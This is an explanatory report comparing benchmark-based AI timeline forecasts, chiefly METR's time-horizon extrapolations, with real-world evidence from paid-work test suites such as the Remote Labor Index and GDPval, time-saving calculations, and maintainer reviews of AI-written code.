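# Real-world automation measures as checks on benchmark-based AI timeline forecasts

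## How benchmark forecasts produce dates, and what counts as a real-world check

AI timeline forecasts estimate when AI will reach a specified level of ability, such as automating software engineering, AI research or most paid work. Many start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Real-world automation measures provide separate evidence from surveys, experiments on people doing their own jobs, records of how people use AI, and statistics on employment and productivity. Benchmark results have improved exponentially for years, while studies of actual work have often found modest effects. How much this discrepancy should change a forecast depends on how the forecaster arrived at the date and what each real-world measure can detect.

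### From a trend to a date

The research institute behind Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes trend extrapolation as the staple method of AI forecasting, surprisingly effective for something so simple. A forecaster picks a measure of capability, fits a growth curve to its past values, decides which value would amount to the milestone, and solves for the time at which the curve gets there. If the measure stands at $M_0$ today and doubles every $D$ days, it reaches the milestone value $M^*$ after

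$$D \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{M^*}{M_0}\right) \text{ days.}$$

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of both today's level and the level the milestone requires, so an error of a factor of two in either one shifts the date by one doubling time. An error in $D$ lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally. The formula also assumes that the measure tracks what people care about. Epoch AI uses the term "streetlighting" for the risk that forecasters extend whatever trend is easiest to measure and leave out the parts of a job that nobody has measured.

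### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because models outgrow individual benchmarks within a few years, and scores on one benchmark do not convert into scores on the next. Human working time gives all tasks a common scale.

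The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a financial testing tool thirty times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, spending a total of 2,529 hours. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had no human timings, so they estimated the length.

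Each AI agent (a model plus the software that gives it tools) then tried every task about eight times. To its results the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped function $\sigma$ that runs from 0 to 1:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, and $h$ and $\beta$ are parameters fitted for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% success rate, the expression inside $\sigma$ must equal $\ln 4$, so the 80% horizon is shorter than $h$ by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$. In the data, that factor was between four and six.

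The last step regresses the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI can work unattended; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human timings come from people new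 to the task, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a first day's work by a new freelancer than to a day's work by an established employee. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' timings.

### A worked extrapolation

In March 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the milestone is a working month of 167 hours and the horizon doubles every 105 days, the horizon has to grow from 16 hours by a factor of 10.4. That takes 3.4 doublings, or 355 days, which gives a date of March 2027.

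METR has since moved to harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The same article gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which fits the plot's recent data better than its full trend since 2019. The table repeats the calculation with each doubling time, for both 50% and 80% success, assuming the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

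| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50% success | One-month tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 105 days | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 207 days (2019–2025 trend) | February 2028 | June 2029 |

The spread is more than two years, and all of it comes from choices that could reasonably go either way. Kwa and colleagues, working from the models of early 2025, had predicted that AI would reach the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Such dates depend heavily on which period the forecaster fits the trend to. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

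The starting level is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for Mythos Preview. METR (2026) had already enlarged that suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. At a 105-day doubling time, the horizon would take just over a year to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

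METR treats each human completion time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 105 days, that would move a forecast date by about four months, which is fairly reassuring. The check did not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself.

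The other reanalysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI bend instead of assuming a straight line. The relation is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time fitted to models whose horizons were in the flat range may overstate how fast later doublings will come.

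### Two milestones

The milestones that matter most in this debate come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI good enough that a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Both definitions depend on what a company would choose to give up, and neither includes a benchmark score.

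Forecasters therefore have to guess which horizon corresponds to which milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His judgement of one model thus removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his own estimate of a four-month doubling time. By August the group had lost some confidence in the approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone, and that people disagree strongly about how much the growth of horizons will speed up. It adds two other measures to extrapolate, including coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work.

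### What counts as a real-world check

AI raises economic output only if several conditions hold. The AI must be able to do the work. The help it gives users must outweigh the work of writing instructions and checking results. People must adopt it for enough of their work to matter, and the time they save must turn into output that somebody wants. Each kind of real-world evidence tests only some of these conditions.

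| Evidence | What it records | Links it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suites built from paid work | Whether finished AI work meets a professional standard | Capability | Time that a person saves by working with the AI |
| Field trials | Speed or output of people at work, with AI allowed or forbidden at random | Capability through to help for the user | People and tasks outside the trial; later models |
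| Surveys | Use and time savings that people report | Help for the user; adoption | Errors in people's own estimates |
| Usage records | How much people use AI, and for what | Adoption | Whether the use made anything faster |
| Economic statistics | Employment, output per hour, growth | Economic output | Which of many causes moved the figures |

Test suites are the real-world measure most similar to benchmarks. Some use whole freelance projects, as the Remote Labor Index does, and others use an organisation's own tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In field trials, people work with the AI, and it may slow them down, as it did the experienced developers in METR's 2025 trial.

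Heavy use of AI tools doesn't establish that overall progress or finished output has increased. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, contributing code faster and running more experiments. It also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with those counts because research has many bottlenecks. An October item in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) points to a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more software was finished, because human review absorbed the gain.

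### The sceptical argument

Sceptics of early dates argue from the far end of this chain back to the near end:

1. If benchmark trends are a sound guide, AI should already be having large effects on real work.
2. Effects that large would be visible in real-world measures.
3. Real-world measures do not show them.
4. So benchmark trends are a poor guide, and the dates drawn from them are too early.

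The worked example gives some support to the opening premise. A 16-hour horizon in March 2026, growing at either of the two faster rates in the table, reaches 70 to 95 hours by December, or roughly two weeks of work. But those hours are for someone without context doing tidy, automatically scored software tasks. METR itself says that even an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. Its November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. Suites of paid work, and studies of whether people accept AI work that has passed its tests, show how much a given horizon should imply about real work. A forecaster who answers the sceptic by saying that it implies little must then require a longer horizon for the milestone.

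Slow adoption, human review and the time firms take to reorganise can keep a real gain in capability from showing up in economic statistics. They obscure it much less in a field trial, which gives workers the tool and times their work. The sceptic's case is therefore stronger when it rests on field trials than on national productivity figures.

The claim that nothing large has shown up is harder to defend now than it was in 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, mainly because METR, after seeing internal data, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Other evidence from inside AI companies is less striking. Agents at OpenAI finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and fail about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the systems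 that run the company's models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an account of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) builds the current sceptical case on figures of that sort. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Even if these ratios are right, their effect on a forecast date depends on whether they stay constant. A constant ratio delays the date by a fixed amount, because AI improves at the same rate on both measures. If AI improves more slowly on real work, the ratio grows, and the delay is longer for more distant milestones. Kwa and colleagues found signs of a constant ratio, since models did worse on the messier tasks in their suite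 but improved on them at a similar pace. Naam argues from OpenAI data for June to October 2026 that the ratio is growing. Five months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and the benchmark horizons in his comparison were inferred from Epoch's index, not measured.

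## Test suites built from paid and professional work

The benchmarks behind most AI timeline forecasts consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched the examples in existing agent benchmarks to a US database of occupations and found them concentrated in computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Since late 2025, several groups have built test suites from the kinds of work that clients and employers pay for. The best scores on these suites now range from 16% to 85%, so forecasters checking a benchmark trend against real-world work could find a suite that supports almost any prior view. To interpret a score, they need to know where the tasks came from, who judged the results, and how much time and money the agent had.

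### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them on the freelance platform Upwork. The researchers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers and paid them an average of $41 for each past work sample. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video animation, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design and audio production. Together they took more than 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000. The mean project took 28.9 hours and the median 11.5, which matches a random sample of Upwork jobs.

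An agent receives the client's brief and input files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, the agent's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides; agreement between evaluators was 94.4%. The team had first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

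The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A nearly finished project counts as a failure, even if a client could fix it in an hour.

The choice of projects biases the automation rate in both directions. The team left out jobs that require talking with a client, working with colleagues, or waiting to judge the result, as in search engine optimisation. Those jobs are probably harder for AI than the projects it kept. But it also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of the projects, and most legal work, for privacy reasons. The remaining projects are mostly visual and audio work, at which current models are relatively weak. The rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all remote work that AI could do.

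When the test suite launched in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, which succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those projects were worth $1,720 in total, about $290 each against an average of $600 for the whole set, so Manus would have earned only 1.2% of the money. Many of the failures were crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%, and some agents submitted eight-second videos when eight minutes were required.

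Scores rose slowly at first. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.75% and Opus 4.6, the leader in February 2026, at 4.17%. The July results were much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The figure first published for Fable 5 was 16.1%, but evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

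Those percentages are 35 of 218 projects and then 38 of 240. Minor differences are meaningless with counts this small, so Opus 4.6's single-project lead over Opus 4.5 is not informative. The sampling error on Fable 5's score is about 4.6 percentage points either way, and the rise from 10 projects in February to 38 in July is well outside that range. Older figures still circulate. *DAYJOB* (2026), an October paper introducing a suite of long healthcare and finance tasks, gives 2.5% as the best result on the Remote Labor Index.

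### GDPval

To build *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it picked the occupations with the largest total wages, keeping only those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, software developers, film editors and property managers, earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In a typical task, a professional uses a supplied price list to prepare a spreadsheet quote for a client of a medical equipment maker. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

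For the main scores, experts in the same occupation grade a subset of 220 tasks. They see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties.

Human experts agree with one another only 71% of the time, so each verdict depends a fair amount on taste. Work that loses can also still be usable. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including 3% catastrophic.

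The best model in the original GDPval paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In February 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), put the top score at 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro (60% wins and 14% ties). By April the top score had reached 84.9%, for GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI left GDPval out of the results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September.

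The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) still runs the public tasks on new models. It found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But its version ranks models only against each other, so it can't show how far ahead of a professional they are.

### Simulated offices, industry exams and frontier domains

Three other suites try to correct weaknesses in these designs. The recruitment company Mercor built APEX-Agents to reproduce the clutter of a real office. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of former bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days acting out client projects, with emails, drafts and spreadsheets. This produced 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by finding the right material. They estimated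 that the tasks would take 1.8 hours on average, and other experts who tried 96 of them finished somewhat faster than estimated.

An AI model grades the output against about four yes-or-no criteria per task, and the agent has to meet all of them to pass. When the benchmark launched in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0%. Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February. Later results are harder to compare because Mercor has kept changing the software environment. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which used a June version of the environment, warns that its scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

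For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects from their own practice that had taken days or weeks. They turned these into 1,490 task instances in 55 fields and keep about 90% of them private so that developers cannot train on them. A program, rather than a human judge, scores each result against reference files hidden from the agent.

Automatic scoring limits the suite to tasks with checkable answers. A task can ask for a copy of an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters, but not for an original design of "a role-playing game with monsters." The suite therefore covers many industries, but only the work in each for which an expert can specify the right output in advance.

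In June 2026 the strongest agent, running GPT-5.5, scored below 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest. The same agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known benchmark of command-line tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the best overall score by September was 59.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, followed by 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. Those figures combine the tiers, so they do not show how much of the improvement came on the hardest tasks.

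GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, software engineering, finance, biology and AI research. It does not aim for broad coverage. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose fields by share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and much ordinary work can't justify the price of the best models. The top score rose from 12% at launch on 1 November to 19.3%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, by 26 November. Safety filters lower some scores by blocking tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment.

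The better selection depends on the forecast. A suite that omits government and real estate is too narrow for forecasting when AI could do most paid work. But the AI Futures Project's milestones concern coding and AI research, and the GDPx fields are more relevant to those than property management is.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| Suite | What counts as success | Top score at launch | Newest top score |
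|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | An expert ranks the work level with or above a professional's | 47.6% (October 2025) | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | The work meets every criterion on a short list | 24.0% (January 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |
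| Agents' Last Exam | The output matches an expert's reference or meets a fixed standard | Under 10% on the hardest tier (June 2026) | 59.3% overall (September 2026) |
| GDPx | Varies by field; all-or-nothing in law and finance | 12% (1 November 2026) | 19.3% (26 November 2026) |

Differences between models explain little of this spread. The same model, GPT-5.2, scored 71% on GDPval, 23% on APEX-Agents and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index within a few months.

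Task length alone does not explain why models score differently on these test suites. The average task takes people 29 hours on the Remote Labor Index, seven on GDPval and two on APEX-Agents, yet models do far worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval. Hours are also an unreliable guide to difficulty across fields. Freelancers earned about $600 for an average project on the Remote Labor Index, or roughly $21 an hour, and Brand and Burnham point out that two hours with an experienced corporate lawyer could cost more than the whole project. They think multimedia projects take people so long partly because of the many fiddly details.

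The type of file explains more. GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly call for text, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index mostly calls for images, video, sound and 3D models, which an agent has to look at or listen to in order to judge their quality. Many of the agents' successes at launch were on the exceptions, such as written reports and charts that require only code. They also did well on some simple sound and image jobs.

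Tidy instructions also help models. A GDPval request comes with everything the worker needs and little else, while an agent in APEX-Agents must search through files from unrelated projects. In an OpenAI experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length by removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

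An agent's score can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the work. Gemini 3 Flash's 24% on APEX-Agents is its chance of meeting every criterion on a single attempt. It met 39.5% of criteria on average. It passed 36.7% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4% all eight times. The gap between full completion and partial credit is even wider on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, where Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks but earned 54.8% with partial credit, according to Clark in *Import AI 464*. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised should care most about the all-eight figure, while one who will check and repair the output can get value from work that doesn't meet every criterion.

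Some of the suites are hard by design. The experts behind APEX-Agents could test draft tasks on leading models and revise them in response, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. SemiAnalysis advertises difficulty as GDPx's most notable feature. A low score at launch is therefore partly the designers' choice, and is weak evidence about how much real work AI can do. Changes in a fixed suite's score are more informative as long as the test conditions stay the same, which they did not on the Remote Labor Index.

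### How much of the rise came from better agent software

In the launch tests, Scale AI's software for agents operating a desktop stopped after an hour by default. Agents could spend at most $30 on a project, but the average attempt cost $2.34. Brand and Burnham note that the desktop came with little of the software the projects needed and ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360.

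For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours per project, installed more than 30 professional programs and supplied a powerful graphics processor where a task needed one. It replaced its own agent software with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and added the ability to operate graphical programs. It also gave each agent a reviewer, a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

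Running an older model under the July conditions would be the cleanest way to measure the effect of these changes. The published results include no such run, but they allow rough bounds on the effect.

Brand and Burnham learned from the developers that Opus 4.5 already had more software and a much longer time limit when the team tested it. It scored 3.75%, only three projects more than Manus at launch. So extra time and software did little by themselves for the models of late 2025.

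The other changes may have mattered more. The score doubled between Opus 4.6, which ran in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and Opus 4.8, which ran in the July setup. If the setup produced the entire doubling and helped Fable 5 by the same factor, Fable 5 would have scored about 8% under the old conditions, still nearly twice as much as Opus 4.6. The score rose 3.8-fold from February to July. On these assumptions, changes in agent software, time and budgets account for a factor of at most 2, and better models for at least 1.9.

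The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer, because both worked in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center set both budgets so that most projects would finish within them, and Fable 5's higher price per token offset some of the difference. Most of the gap between 8.3% and 15.8% is therefore probably due to the model. The bound could still be wrong if stronger models make better use of a critic and a long session, because the setup would then have helped Fable 5 more than Opus 4.8.

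Gains from setup are real, since a customer can buy the same tools, but they are harder to repeat. Giving agents 24 hours instead of one removed a limit that had held them back, while extending that to 24 days may not help much. A trend line from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore mixes steady progress in models with a change in the test that might happen only once.

Larger budgets also weaken the link between the automation rate and savings. A client who tried Fable 5 first on every project would avoid paying a freelancer 15.8% of the time, which would save about $95 per project if the successful projects were of average value. At launch, the successful projects were worth less than half the average. An attempt that used the full $150 budget would therefore cost more than it saved on average. Average spending was presumably well below that limit, and the price of a given level of ability may fall.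 But at these rates, an agent can become able to do a project before using it saves money.

### Delegating tasks and replacing jobs

Brand and Burnham conclude that even a future model scoring close to 100% on all of these suites would not automate the professions involved. In every suite they reviewed, the agent receives one fixed request, works alone and hands in a result. Nobody changes the requirements halfway through or mentions a company policy that the client forgot to write down. Brand and Burnham expect workers to delegate tasks to such a model and spend more of their time planning and checking, much as programmers have begun to do with coding agents.

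Survey data from one of the suites support their view. Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers how they spent their time. They reported spending just 47% of it on core activities and the rest on administration, communication, meetings, learning and unproductive time. The tasks in APEX-Agents come from the core activities. An agent that did all of them perfectly would leave more than half of these professionals' current hours unchanged, at least until employers rearranged the work around it.

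Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work are more demanding because models also have to gather context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra still scored 65% on average, though models fell short of the standard for an employee. So the best models now do a large part of each task but cannot take over the role, much as the February review predicted.

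The conclusion is weaker for freelancers, because a job on Upwork is often a single task, while an employee who delegates a task still has a job. If a client can get an acceptable logo or floor plan by delegating to an agent, the freelancer has nothing left to do. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks what will happen to online employment when the Remote Labor Index reaches 80%, and bets that AI will gain economically useful abilities faster than people find new things to do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work, without having trained specifically for it, would probably have general enough skills to learn new jobs as they appeared.

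But that argument concerns an AI that can do all remote work, and the index leaves out client-facing and team work, so even a perfect score would not show that an AI meets that condition. This matters for timeline forecasts because their usual milestones involve replacing human workers. An Automated Coder, for instance, would have to make up for everything that human engineers do between well-specified tasks. High scores on these suites are probably necessary for that, but they are not sufficient.

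### Parity with experts and muted economic effects

On GDPval, by contrast, AI models' scores neared parity with professionals in 2025 and have since passed it, in occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Yet in June 2026 Sun and colleagues wrote that AI's impact on economic output had been "surprisingly muted". A sceptic can conclude that a high score on realistic tasks is weak evidence of economic value, and that forecasters should be equally wary of other benchmarks.

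Patwardhan and colleagues supplied part of the answer themselves, in an appendix on time savings. Suppose a professional tries the AI once, checks the result and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. If the task takes the professional $H$ minutes unaided, the AI needs $M$ minutes, checking takes $R$ minutes and the AI succeeds with probability $w$, the speed-up is

$$\frac{H}{M + R + (1-w)H}.$$

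On the 220 graded tasks, professionals averaged 404 minutes to do a task ($H$) and 109 minutes to review a model's output ($R$). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes ($M$) and succeeded 39% of the time. It was 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been slower than without AI. Using a model saves time only if its success rate exceeds $(M+R)/H$, or about 28%.

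The same formula gives a speed-up of 1.24 at 47.6%, the headline score that seemed to put AI near parity with experts in 2025. This speed-up applies only to whole tasks that suit the AI and come with complete instructions, and it excludes the time needed to write those instructions. Despite the headline score, the suite's own figures therefore implied muted economic effects in 2025.

This defence has weakened as scores have risen. At GPT-5.5's success rate of 84.9%, with the same times for working and checking, the speed-up would be 2.3. Even a model that never failed would reach only 3.6, because someone would still have to check its work. But a worker who did most of the job this way ought to notice a speed-up of 2.3, and so should the employer. The formula also undersells the AI in some ways, because much of the work that loses a comparison is good enough to use or repair, and people's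 own work needs checking too. However, it leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that gets through.

Either few people are using AI this way, or the suite makes real work look easier than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues emphasise slow adoption. They compare AI with electricity and computers, which took decades to spread through the economy, and offer capability tests as an earlier signal. If slow adoption is the explanation, firms that reorganise around AI should already show large gains. If the tasks are too tidy, models should do much worse when they have to find the context for themselves. They did much worse when OpenAI shortened the prompts. GPT-5.2's far lower score on APEX-Agents is further evidence, although stricter grading accounts for some of the difference. The tidiness of the tasks is therefore part of the explanation, but it is hard to tell from test suites how large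 a part, since none of them measures adoption.

Sun and colleagues mostly blame the tests. They expect that once agents can pass Agents' Last Exam, progress on it may begin to show up in the economy. The best score had reached 59.3% by September, so evidence on that prediction could arrive fairly soon. But their experts, too, had to specify every task's inputs, software and expected output before it could enter the suite, so an agent could pass the exam without having to work out what a client wants.

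## Passing a test versus producing work that people accept

Agents' Last Exam and most coding benchmarks use a program to decide whether an AI has succeeded. Clients and employers instead judge whether they would use the work as it stands. Code can pass every test and still lack documentation, violate the project's conventions, or break something the tests don't cover. METR's time horizons also rest mostly on automatic scoring, so part of the discrepancy between benchmarks and real work could come from the scoring rather than the choice of tasks.

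### What tests of code miss

METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to adopt, had already done the same tasks, spending between 20 minutes and four hours on each and averaging 1.3 hours. METR ran the maintainers' own tests, which were hidden from the agent, on the agent's code. The code passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

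METR staff also reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand to judge whether the project could adopt each one without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem found by reviewers | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
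| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core function were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. Four passing attempts are too few to establish much, but they don't suggest that a model that gets the core function right also avoids the other problems. Every attempt had at least three of the five problems.

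One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. Unlike the maintainer's version, the agent's version checks the type of each argument. The agent's version also contains a branch for a count of zero that can never run, because the line before it adds one to the count. A maintainer could notice these differences by reading the code, but a test that checks only results can't detect them, because neither affects the result on valid input.

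Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about an hour, and its 38% success rate under automatic scoring, on tasks averaging 1.3 hours, is close to what that horizon predicts. The core logic of the tasks was therefore not unusually hard. The mismatch with the benchmark appeared only when people read the code.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers usually write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. This seems to be the smaller error, at least on the benchmark METR studied. Maintainers reviewed code that had failed the benchmark's tests and found a wrongly rejected solution on only one of 27 issues.

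### Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench

The 2025 reviewers worked for METR, not for the projects, and they reviewed only one model's work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study with four active maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and maintainers merge the ones they accept. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects on which the best models of the time scored well.

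The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 of the issues. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. In the main analysis, changes that failed SWE-bench's tests counted as rejected.

Maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejections were probably over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated these changes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this strictness.

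After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The published figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of issues on average, and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 21%, or a little over 30% after adjustment. So roughly half of the work that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the AI, because the human changes were final versions, usually revised after feedback, while the agents had one attempt.

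It is much less clear whether acceptance improved as fast as test scores. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR considers the evidence for slower growth weak.

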